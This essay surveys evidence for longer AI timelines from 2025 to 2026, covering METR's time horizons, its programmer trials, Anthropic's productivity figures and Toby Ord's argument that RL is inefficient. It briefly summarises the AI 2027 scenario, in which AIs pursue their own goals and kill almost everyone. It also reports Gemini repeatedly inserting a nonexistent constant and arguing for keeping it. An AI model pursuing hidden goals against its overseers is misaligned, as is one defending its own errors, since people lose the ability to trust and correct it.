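# Evidence for longer AI timelines from people close to AI safety in 2025

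## What the short forecasts of early 2025 rested on

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Ideally it is a probability distribution over dates, but most people quote a single year, usually the median, the year by which they think there is a 50% chance that AI will have reached that level. The level is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Forecasters define AGI differently, so some apparent disagreements about dates are disagreements about what counts as AGI.

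AGI timelines got a lot shorter around the start of 2025. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in January that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought it was probably three to five years away, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought a "country of geniuses in a data centre" was quite likely within two to three. Opinion then reversed. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, made for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rob Wiblin (2026) says that in the second half of the year people expected AI to disrupt the world even later than they had before the excitement began. Forecasts on Metaculus, a prediction site, changed less than the mood did, with the date for strong AGI moving from July 2031 to November 2033.

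*The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* (2025), from the AI newsletter Transformer, said "bearish" timelines were in vogue by December. In the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, Malcolm Murray, who co-wrote the International AI Safety Report, said one reason was that people had realised how "jagged" AI performance is, strong on some tasks and weak on others that look no harder.

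The more interesting evidence for longer timelines came from people who expected AGI and thought it would matter enormously, not from those who had never thought much of the technology. Some were closer than others to AI safety, the field that works on preventing catastrophes from advanced AI. Toby Ord, a philosopher, wrote *The Precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's survival, including AI. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is an institute that measures what AI systems can do unaided. Its founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the AI 2027 scenario, is also a former OpenAI researcher. Dwarkesh Patel hosts a podcast on which he questions AI researchers at length. Andrej Karpathy helped found OpenAI and led AI work at Tesla, but he isn't a safety researcher.

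Among people close to AI safety, "later" is a relative term. Wiblin puts Ord among those with medium timelines of about ten years. Helen Toner, a policy researcher, pointed out in April 2025 that a forecast of decades used to count as short.

### Reasoning models

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of one. In pre-training, the first stage of its training, it learns to predict the next token across roughly an internet's worth of text. Given "Pleased to meet", for example, it should predict "you". The model picks up a vast amount of knowledge this way, because knowledge helps with prediction. Developers then train it further to follow instructions.

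In reinforcement learning (RL), by contrast, the model makes many attempts at a task, and the training procedure adjusts it towards the attempts that succeed. This requires a way to tell success from failure, which is easiest when a computer can check the result, for example by comparing the answer to a maths problem with the known answer or by running a set of tests on a program. OpenAI used RL of this kind to build o1 and o3, the first reasoning models. Before answering, a reasoning model writes a long chain of thought, which is intermediate text where it can try an approach, find a mistake and start again.

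Inference means running a trained model to get an answer. Training is a fixed cost, but the developer or the user pays for inference at every use, and a longer chain of thought costs more because it uses more tokens. Reasoning models had improved partly because RL had made them better at reasoning and partly because they used far more computation on each answer. Wiblin notes that it was hard at first to tell how much each change had contributed.

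The new models did things the previous generation had failed at badly. People with short forecasts also hoped that skill learned on checkable problems would carry over to messy ones. They had a decent precedent, because training models to follow instructions had generalised surprisingly well to almost everything users asked for. According to Wiblin, though, the skill learned on checkable problems mostly didn't carry over as 2025 went on. The models got much better at maths and code without suddenly being able to book a flight or organise an event. When autonomy did seem to be improving, around the turn of 2026, he credited specific training on such tasks.

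### METR's time horizon

People at first judged the jump from reasoning models by impression, and METR then supplied a measurement. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled people on most of them. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes nearly an hour, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies with custom graphics-chip code takes eight hours. The researchers then had AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) attempt the same tasks and recorded how often each agent succeeded.

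For each model they fitted a logistic curve, which one can write as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs for the task and β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. The remaining quantity, h, is the time horizon. When t equals h the probability is one half, so the horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. It is a measure of difficulty and not of how long the AI works. On METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* page, the institute explains that agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

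Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's leading model that March, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. The best models of the time almost always succeeded on tasks under four minutes, but succeeded less than a tenth of the time on tasks over about four hours. The horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and this trend got more attention than the 50-minute figure.

METR plotted this on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the step from one minute to ten takes up as much room as the step from ten to a hundred. Anything that doubles at a steady rate forms a straight line on such an axis, which makes the trend easy to extend. Kwa and colleagues extended theirs to a working month, or 167 hours, and got a date between late 2028 and early 2031. They chose a month partly because new employees start to be useful after about that long.

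The extrapolation is less sensitive to measurement error than it looks. According to METR's own summary, also titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the dates would move by only about two years if every measurement were off by a factor of ten. (A factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings, which take 23 months at seven months each.) The horizon at 80% success was several times shorter than at 50%, but it doubled at almost the same rate. Toby Ord used this in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) to calculate that if a model can do a task half the time now, a model 14 months later should do it 80% of the time.

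The forecast date for AI completing month-long tasks is very sensitive to the growth rate of time horizons. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gave the doubling time as seven months, possibly falling to four in 2024. Fitting the trend only to models from 2024 and 2025 moved the date about two and a half years earlier, but that fit used very few models. The newest data point in April 2025 supported the faster pace, as *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini* gave o3 a horizon of about an hour and a half, significantly above the long-run trend. METR's 2026 data later supported it too, according to *METR time horizons now 10x/year*.

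### AI that does AI research

Forecasts of AGI by 2027 also depend on a third argument. If AI can do AI research, then progress in AI speeds up further progress, and a trend line fitted to the past will underestimate how fast AI improves.

The best-known version of this argument is a story, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on April 3. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. By early 2026, OpenBrain's algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI help. The AI Futures Project's web edition of *AI 2027* calls this a progress multiplier of 1.5, meaning that a week of research with AI achieves what would otherwise take a week and a half. The multiplier applies only to algorithms, which *AI 2027* estimates account for about half of AI progress, with the rest coming from more computing power. A multiplier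 of 1.5 therefore speeds up overall progress by only about a quarter. But in January 2027 the multiplier reaches three, and within the year the AIs surpass people at everything.

Meanwhile, China steals the company's model, and staff find signs that the AIs are pursuing their own goals. In one ending, the company races on, and by 2030 the AIs have killed almost everyone. In the other, it slows down for a few months, switches to a safer design, and gets lucky.

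Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's co-author, described Kokotajlo's early reasoning for short timelines in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026). AI already seemed very good at nearly everything except long tasks with many steps, so the remaining work was mainly to train it on those. METR's chart appeared to show AI improving at exactly such tasks.

The accompanying forecast used the chart directly. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimated when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task its best engineer does, 30 times faster, and cheaply enough to run 30 copies for every human engineer. One of their two models started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland's central guess was that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years on METR's kind of task. Taking a working year as 2,000 hours, that is a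 bit over 16 doublings, or six years at a constant rate. But Lifland also gave a 45% chance to growth in which every doubling takes 10% less time than the last. In that case 16 doublings take about three years, and the series 4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) adds up to 45 months, after which the horizon is infinite. A good deal of the short forecast therefore hung on a judgement about the shape of the curve, for which the data gave only slight support. (The model made other adjustments too, for cost and for AI speeding up research along the way.)

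Automating research also takes more than a superhuman coder. Wiblin reports that later in the year people again raised the objection that AI companies do much besides software engineering, so even free, instant code might speed up research only modestly before something else held it back.

*AI 2027* was named for a year earlier than its authors' median forecasts. For the superhuman coder, Lifland gave a median of 2030, Jurkovic gave 2028, and a group of professional forecasters at FutureSearch gave 2033. For AGI, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031; both moved later during 2025. The authors claimed that 2027 was the mode, the single most likely year. The median falls later than the mode when a distribution has a long tail of late dates, as these did. The scenario also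 kept its dates because Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 when the writing started, and Lifland told AXRP that shifting the plot by a year or two would have taken a lot of work. Scott Alexander's launch post, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", which few headlines repeated.

### From ninety minutes to a working month

In April 2025, o3's horizon was 1.5 hours. To reach 167 hours, it has to grow about 111-fold, which is about 6.8 doublings. That takes 48 months, until spring 2029, if the horizon doubles every seven months, and 27 months, until summer 2027, if it doubles every four. Forecasters who agree on what AI can do today can therefore differ by almost two years because they assume different doubling times.

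Evidence that the trend will slow would push these dates back. Suppose the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% longer than the one before, a scenario Lifland and Jurkovic gave a 10% chance. AI would then be able to do tasks that take a person a working month after a little over five years instead of four. With a constant doubling time of one year, it would reach that point in early 2032. Anyone arguing for later dates on these grounds has to show that whatever drove the recent gains is running out.

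Alternatively, the trend could continue but become unaffordable. A horizon measures whether a model succeeds regardless of cost, and a model that completes a month's work for more than a month's salary will not replace many people. The cost ratio matters here, which is the AI's cost to complete a task divided by a person's. This ratio was low at first. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated from METR's data that the AIs were about 30 times cheaper than people on the median task, and perhaps five to ten times cheaper on average. Five doublings of the ratio would eliminate even the 30-fold advantage.

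Even if the trend is steady, it might measure the wrong thing. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, whereas most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and results that no algorithm can grade. Kwa and colleagues saw part of the problem when they tried some of METR's own programming jobs, on which outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. A horizon of an hour and a half based on the contractors' times would be only 5 to 18 minutes based on the maintainers'. The validity of the measure was still in question in October 2026, when *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) refitted METR's data and found a model that predicted success better than the standard method.

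If horizons double every seven months, a constant discount of that size adds one to two and a half years to a forecast, which weakens the case for a short one but doesn't rule it out. A difference in growth rates would be worse, because the gap would keep widening. One commenter on *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini* guessed that horizons would double every three to four months on the well-defined tasks that suit RL, and every seven months on realistic work. If so, the ratio of the horizon on METR's tests to the horizon on realistic work would grow by a factor of about eleven in two years.

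## The trial in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers

METR's time horizons measure what AI can do alone. In early 2025 METR also tested AI on ordinary work directed by people. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks on software they knew well, some with AI tools and some without. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, which surprised almost everyone, including the programmers.

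The programmers worked on open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. On average, the projects were about ten years old and had over 1.1 million lines of code, and the programmers had contributed to them for five years. METR paid the programmers $150 an hour.

### How the trial worked

Each programmer listed real jobs the project needed, such as fixing bugs or adding features, and where possible split up any that would take more than two hours. They forecast how long each job would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for that job.

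If the coin flip allowed AI, the programmer could use any AI tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, along with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, among the best models at the time. When AI wasn't allowed, they could still use a search engine. They usually recorded their screens and reported how long each job took, including any changes reviewers asked for.

Earlier studies of programmers at work mostly counted lines of code or the number of changes submitted. AI can raise both without anyone getting more done, because it may write longer code or lead people to submit work in smaller pieces. METR avoided this by listing the tasks before randomly choosing which ones allowed AI, and by measuring how long each task took.

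Becker and colleagues define the effect of AI as

S = E[time with AI allowed] / E[time with AI forbidden] − 1

where E means the expected, or average, value. If AI halved the time, S would be −50%, and if it doubled the time, S would be +100%. Dividing one raw average by the other gave +34%. But judging by the programmers' forecasts, chance had put slightly harder jobs in the AI group, so the researchers fitted a regression that adjusts for forecast difficulty. That gave +19%. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, ran from +2% to +39%. A slowdown too small to notice would fit the data, but a large speed-up would not.

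### The gap between felt and measured speed

The programmers had forecast that AI would save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. METR also gave 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts a detailed description of the trial and paid them for accurate predictions of the result. Their predictions were further off than the programmers'.

| | Effect of AI on time taken | Time for a job that takes two hours without AI |
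|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 73 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 74 minutes |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% | 91 minutes |
| Programmers' belief afterwards | −20% | 96 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 143 minutes |

The programmers could generally tell which jobs would take longer. The correlation between their forecasts and the actual times was about 0.6, both with AI and without it. But they misjudged how AI would affect their speed.

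The programmers thought AI had cut their time by 20%, which would have made them 1.25 times as fast. They actually took 19% longer, which made them 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5.

### Why the jobs took longer

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence for five and against six, and couldn't tell either way on the other nine.

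One of the five factors was that the AI was unreliable. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Three quarters of them read every line of AI code they used, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to it. One wasted at least an hour trying to get AI to solve a problem, then deleted the result and started again by hand. The AI also did worse in large and complicated projects, and it lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. A maintainer may know, for example, that an odd-looking line has to stay because some old data depends on it.

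The programmers' skill was another reason for the slowdown. AI slowed them more on the kinds of job they knew best, and sometimes helped a lot on unfamiliar ones. One programmer said that using a particular feature of Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, for the first time would have taken three hours longer without AI.

The last of the five was over-optimism. The programmers didn't notice that AI was wasting their time, so they kept using it even though they didn't have to. Had they noticed, they could have avoided the slowdown by working without it.

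The researchers ruled out several mundane explanations for the slowdown. The programmers mostly used the best models available. Those who worked in similar editors with and without AI still took 24% longer with it. In 54 recordings of jobs where AI was not allowed, the researchers found only three cases of programmers using it anyway. The result also held with other ways of measuring time, with other statistical methods and after a check on the jobs that programmers had dropped.

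Several explanations for the slowdown remained open. Some programmers may have overused AI because they were in an experiment about it. They may have lacked practice with Cursor, although METR saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours. They may have accepted slower work because using AI took less effort. They may also have done more than the job required. When they could use AI, they wrote 47% more code per forecast hour of work, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16), and longer code isn't necessarily better. Cursor also had the models generate few tokens, and longer reasoning might have changed the result. The researchers warn against relying on any single comparison, because dividing up the work of 16 people leaves little data in each group.

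One participant was the only active maintainer of jsdom, which reproduces much of a web browser's engine in about a million lines of code. The maintainer did nine jobs with AI and ten without, on weekends in March and April 2025. The AI could write several good tests in a row but then went badly wrong, and it kept ignoring the style of the surrounding files. Google's Gemini repeatedly added a constant that doesn't exist in the official web standard, and produced long arguments for keeping it. One batch of tests took four hours and twenty minutes instead of the expected hour. The maintainer found it more fun to get an agent to do repetitive work than to do it by hand, but didn't think it was any faster. In hindsight, it might have been better to write detailed instructions for all nine jobs, run nine agents at once and review the results.

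METR's researchers didn't claim that AI slows most programmers, or that it fails to help in other kinds of work. They thought AI might well greatly speed up work on new projects and unfamiliar code, and that better models, or better use of existing ones, could speed up even the programmers in the trial. In early tests, agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution for some of the same projects, but they left out tests and documentation, or broke the project's style rules.

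The slowdown is more consistent with METR's time horizons than it appears. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its own staff. If the same ratio holds between outsiders and the programmers in this trial, a job that takes these programmers two hours would be a 10- to 36-hour job on the time-horizon scale. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a 50-minute horizon, should have failed at most such jobs when working on its own.

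### From 16 programmers to AI laboratories

A slowdown in one kind of programming, with the tools available in one spring, is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. The gap between how fast the programmers thought they were and how fast they were matters more for timelines. The shortest forecasts depend on AI speeding up AI research, and much of the evidence that this has begun comes from people at AI companies describing how much AI helps them. If experienced programmers can think they are 25% faster when they are slower, such reports deserve less weight.

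How much less depends on whether researchers in AI laboratories make the same error. If they also overrated AI by a factor of 1.5, a reported speed-up of 1.5 times, which is what *AI 2027* described for algorithmic progress in early 2026, would mean no real speed-up. A reported fourfold speed-up would mean a real one of about 2.7 times.

There's little reason to expect exactly the same factor, though. It comes from 16 people, and METR knew of no other study that had compared self-reports with an experiment on the same people and the same measure. AI companies have large, mature codebases too, but their researchers also write a lot of new code for experiments, and METR expected AI to help more with that. They also get new models early and have more practice with them, but programming is only part of their job.

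The argument also only works against forecasts that rely on these reports. Someone who expects AGI soon because METR's time horizons have been doubling every few months doesn't need to trust anyone's impression of their own productivity. Discounting the reports removes a reason to think that AI research has already sped up, but it isn't evidence that such a speedup is impossible.

### The second trial

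METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and published the results the following February (METR, 2026). The data covered 57 programmers and over 800 tasks. Ten had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and newer.

For the ten who returned, jobs took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new recruits, they took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero. METR still thought that AI was probably speeding programmers up more by early 2026 than it had a year earlier, partly because of what participants said in interviews, but METR considered the trial very weak evidence about how much more.

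The main problem was that many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. In a trial like this, that reluctance makes AI look less useful than it is. Suppose a programmer has ten jobs that would each take 100 minutes by hand. AI saves 4 minutes on each of five jobs and 50 minutes on each of the other five, cutting the total time by 27%. But the programmer knows that a coin flip might forbid AI on any job they submit, so they hold back the five where AI saves 50 minutes, and the trial measures a saving of only 4%.

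Between 30% and 50% of the programmers told METR they had kept some jobs out of the trial. One admitted to avoiding jobs that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. Some programmers also refused to join, and if they were the ones who gain most from AI, the trial measured the average gain among those who gain less. A third bias arose after the coin flip, because some programmers were less likely to finish a job if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those jobs. If the abandoned jobs are the longest ones, the average time without AI is too low, which again makes AI look worse.

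METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the restrictions. Some programmers worked on something else while an agent was running, so it was hard to say how long a task had taken.

The data contain only modest signs that these biases hide a large effect. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reports a time saving of 6% for the whole sample. The saving was 12% on jobs where programmers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The programmer who gained most saved about 25%. TFD also calculated that if half of the jobs and programmers were missing, and these resembled the most favourable ones in the data, the saving would be about 20%. It could be higher still, because jobs that nobody submitted might have had larger savings than any in the data. But the trial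 provides no direct evidence that AI was making these programmers several times faster.

The returning programmers' result suggests that the slowdown was temporary. Their estimate changed from a slowdown to a speedup in under a year, despite a bias in the opposite direction. Anyone who took the first trial as a sign that AI tools would stay useless for expert work should have changed their mind by February 2026.

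### Time saved and value gained

METR then tried methods that required fewer resources. METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts of seven of its technical staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January. It used a language model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work. The estimates were 1.5 to 13 times as long as the staff had actually spent, depending on the person. The person with the largest time savings usually ran more than two agents at once. METR's trials had assigned tasks one at a time, so they may have missed gains from working in parallel.

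METR treats these figures as a rough upper limit on how much more productive its staff became, partly because people do different work when they have AI. In a sample of one person's work, nearly half of the estimated time was for things they wouldn't have done without AI.

METR therefore distinguishes between two measures. Uplift on old tasks is how much faster a person could do the work they did before they had AI. Uplift on new tasks is how much longer the work they do now would take without it. If someone spends four hours a day coding and four in meetings, and AI makes coding four times faster, the old day's work now takes five hours instead of eight (one of coding and four of meetings), an uplift of 1.6. If they continue to code for four hours a day, the new day's work would take 20 hours without AI instead of eight (16 of coding and four of meetings), an uplift of 2.5. The second figure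 includes the full time it would take to write the extra code by hand, even though the person may never have thought the code worth that much time.

The difference can be much bigger than this. In a calculation by METR (2026), AI cuts the time for the tasks people use it on by 80% but raises total output by only about 17%, and METR thinks even 17% is probably too high.

For a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately. The median answer was that AI made people three times faster but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR phrased the question. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. They knew about the earlier trial, which may have made them more accurate or just more cautious. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on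 two or more questions. Two of them had public work that METR could check, and METR was confident that both had overstated the gain. (Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the sample may not be very representative.)

### More code, but less extra software

Other researchers looked at what programmers produced, which avoids asking anyone to give up AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double the number of accepted pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which someone normally reviews before it goes in.

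By April 2026 the number per active programmer had roughly doubled, from 21.2 a month to 44.3. To estimate how much of this was due to AI, He and colleagues compared how each programmer's output changed after they started using AI with how output changed over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate was that AI had raised output by 46%. Output rose by about 12% when a programmer first used AI, and the rest of the gain came as they used it more. Two other statistical methods gave increases of only 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero, although He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

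Using AI raised output by 44% in code that the company had started since 2022. In older code it raised output by 12%, which could have been chance. This fits METR's first trial, in which the 16 programmers worked on old code. Their slowdown may have had as much to do with the projects as with the models.

The company's programmers don't seem to have met the target by splitting up their work, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The share of changes that staff later reversed didn't rise. But the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Software did much of the reviewing instead. He and his colleagues had no direct measure of what the extra code was worth.

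In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on over 100,000 programmers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, to compare people who adopted AI tools with similar people from a year earlier. Programmers who had adopted every kind of tool, up to agents that work unattended, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They recorded 2.8 times as many changes and worked on 1.5 times as many projects, but put out only 1.3 times as many releases, the finished versions that users can install. In four large app stores, the number of new apps generally rose, but total use of new apps did not.

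Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink because each stage still needs people. Someone has to review the code, decide what to build and prepare the release. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily AI output can replace human effort at the next stage, is only 0.25. To see what this implies, let X be the amount of code and H the human effort at the next stage, set both to 1 at the start, and give them equal weight. Output is then

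Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where the exponent comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. If AI doubles the amount of code and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. With unlimited code, it rises by 26%. (The equal weights are only for illustration.)

AI companies may not have the same bottlenecks as app makers. A research team doesn't need to find customers for an experiment, though it does need chips to run it on. But the pattern is still a good reason not to assume that several times as much code means several times as much progress. This objection differs from the one raised by METR's first trial, because the programmers on GitHub did write more code, regardless of how they felt about it, and most of the gain disappeared at later stages.

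### Anthropic's figures on its own staff

Anthropic has published several estimates of how much AI speeds up its own work. In an early survey, its employees reported using Claude for 60% of their work and getting a 50% boost in productivity. In March 2026 the company polled 130 people on its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model. The median respondent thought they produced about four times as much with it as they would without any AI. Anthropic published this figure the next month in the model's *System Card* (2026).

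Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, didn't believe that AI had made Anthropic's employees four times as productive. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he takes the number literally to mean that Anthropic would be equally well off if it gave up all AI and its technical staff did everything four times faster, including meetings and thinking. He guessed, with low confidence, that the equivalent speedup was actually about 1.55 times. An employee who says that today's tasks would take four times as long without AI may be right, but that is closer to METR's uplift on new tasks and doesn't imply a fourfold gain for the company.

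Greenblatt's median forecast for an AI that could fully automate coding was four years. If the fourfold figure were true, that would have dropped to about 1.3 years, and the forecast for AI matching people at AI research would have dropped from five years to two and a half. Greenblatt wanted Anthropic to publish the exact question and say how seriously it took the answers.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, and that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. It said the poll had asked about the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway, which should have excluded some of the work they did only because AI made it easy. It expected the true figure to be somewhat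 below four, and cited METR's finding that programmers overestimate how much AI helps them.

Some of Anthropic's other evidence doesn't depend on people's own sense of their productivity. The company regularly asks its models to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The improvement is large and real, but the task has a fixed goal and an automatic score.

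Choosing what to work on is harder to test. Anthropic found moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path, then asked Claude what it would have done instead. Another copy of Claude, which could see how things had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. When the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

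Thomas Kwa, who led METR's work on time horizons, thought that the amount of code alone implied a substantial speed-up. Kwa (2026) calculated that, under standard economic models, coding agents must have more than doubled the productivity of Anthropic's researchers if engineers merged eight times as much code and each line was as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagreed. That each line was as good and as concise is a strong assumption, given that GitHub programmers with AI wrote 17 times as much code for 1.3 times as many releases.

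In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin was less sure that faster coding alone would double the speed of research. As AI takes over coding, researchers spend less time on it, and other parts of the job matter more. Anthropic had already found that its staff couldn't review code as fast as Claude could write it.

METR's first trial can't settle this disagreement. If Anthropic's staff overrated AI by the same factor of 1.5 as the 16 programmers, their fourfold gain would be about 2.7, which fits Kwa's argument and is well above Greenblatt's guess of 1.55. His guess also requires that the staff answered a different question from the one that matters. By Greenblatt's rough formula, AI progress as a whole would be about 1.2 times as fast as without AI help if the true figure is 1.55, and about 1.5 times if it is 2.7. In July 2025 it was reasonable to wonder whether AI tools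 sped up expert programmers at all. A year later the argument was about how much they sped up AI research, which is a much weaker basis for a long timeline.

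## How little information reinforcement learning gives per unit of computation

Another argument for longer timelines concerns reinforcement learning (RL), the training method behind the reasoning models. In September 2025 Toby Ord published the essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, which also appeared on the site of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. He wrote that OpenAI had increased pre-training by a factor of a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4, and that this had produced much of its progress. Since then pre-training had grown little, and developers had put their extra effort into RL. Ord argued that RL gives a model far less to learn from than pre-training does for the same amount of computation.

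### Bits per token

The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit of information when both answers are equally likely. Identifying one of N equally likely options takes log₂ N bits. GPT-3 had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and GPT-4 about 100,000, so seeing the next token gives a model at most about 16 bits. The actual amount is lower because text is predictable. A model that predicts only from how common each token is can still learn about 11 bits from the next one. Once training is well under way, the model can predict much of the text from context, and Ord put the remaining information at about 3 bits per token.

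Ord checked this against the size of GPT-4, which he took to have about a trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. These could store about 30 trillion bits, or 3 bits for each of the roughly 10 trillion tokens of training text. He was surprised that the two figures matched so well, and guessed that the model wastes some of the information and some of the storage in about equal measure.

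In RL, the model writes a whole attempt before it gets any reward. If the reward is pass or fail, the model gets at most one bit of information from the attempt, however long it is. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per problem on the AIME, an American maths competition for school students, and a later version used 23,000. Ord therefore took 10,000 tokens as a reasonable length for an attempt, which gives at most 1/10,000 = 0.0001 bits per token.

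Agents need longer attempts. METR let o3 use about 16 million tokens on each task when it measured the model's 1.5-hour time horizon, counting both what the model read and what it wrote. Ord guessed that o3 typically wrote about a million. At that length RL gives 0.000001 bits per token, a hundred times less than before. The ratio of pre-training to RL is then the number of bits per token in pre-training multiplied by the length of an attempt:

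| Length of an attempt | Ratio at 3 bits per token | Ratio at 16 bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 3,000 | 16,000 |
| 10,000 tokens | 30,000 | 160,000 |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 3 million | 16 million |

Ord's stated range of 1,000 to 1,000,000 is lower than these figures. It matches the lengths of the attempts, as if each token of pre-training gave one bit. The column for 3 bits is more relevant because a developer deciding between more pre-training and more RL already has a well-trained model.

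The calculation also assigns every token the same cost, although generating text costs more than reading it. A model can process all the tokens of an existing text at once, but it has to generate new ones one at a time.

Even one bit per attempt is a best case. If a model succeeds with probability p, the average information in a pass-or-fail result is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At p = 0.5 this is exactly 1 bit. At p = 0.99 it is 0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.64, or about 0.08 bits, because an expected success gives little information. A developer needs about 12 attempts at that rate to get as much information as one attempt gives at 50%. Ord pointed out that this could be a problem for reliability, since many practical uses need success rates above 99%. It also makes the obvious remedy, training on shorter tasks, less useful if the model is already good at them.

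### What the ceiling leaves out

Ord cautioned that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that a model may learn far less in pre-training, RL or both. Developers can also give partial credit. A reward written as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, though Ord doubted that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. Bits also differ in value, since whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty forum comment is worth very little. Ord accepted that the argument might therefore be much weaker than it first appears, but thought a factor of a million was probably large enough to matter in practice.

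Wiblin overstated this when he told listeners that Ord had estimated the "compute efficiency" of RL at perhaps a millionth of pre-training's. That would mean RL needs a million times as much computation for the same improvement, which is a much stronger claim than saying its maximum information per unit of computation is a millionth of pre-training's.

### Patel's second penalty

In November 2025, Dwarkesh Patel added to the argument in a post, *bits per sample*. He split learning efficiency into two factors:

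Bits/FLOP = Samples/FLOP × Bits/Sample

A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and a sample is one example or attempt that the model learns from. Long attempts reduce the number of samples per FLOP. Patel argued that RL also provides little information per sample for most of training, because a weak model almost always fails.

His example is a model completing "The sky is". In pre-training, it learns that the next word is "blue". In RL, it guesses "halcyon" and learns only that this was wrong, then guesses "serendipity", and may continue for around 100,000 guesses. If the model gives the right answer a probability of p, learning the answer provides −log₂ p bits, whereas learning only whether its guess was right provides H(p) bits on average.

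| Chance of the right answer | Bits from being told the answer | Bits from pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 1 in 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

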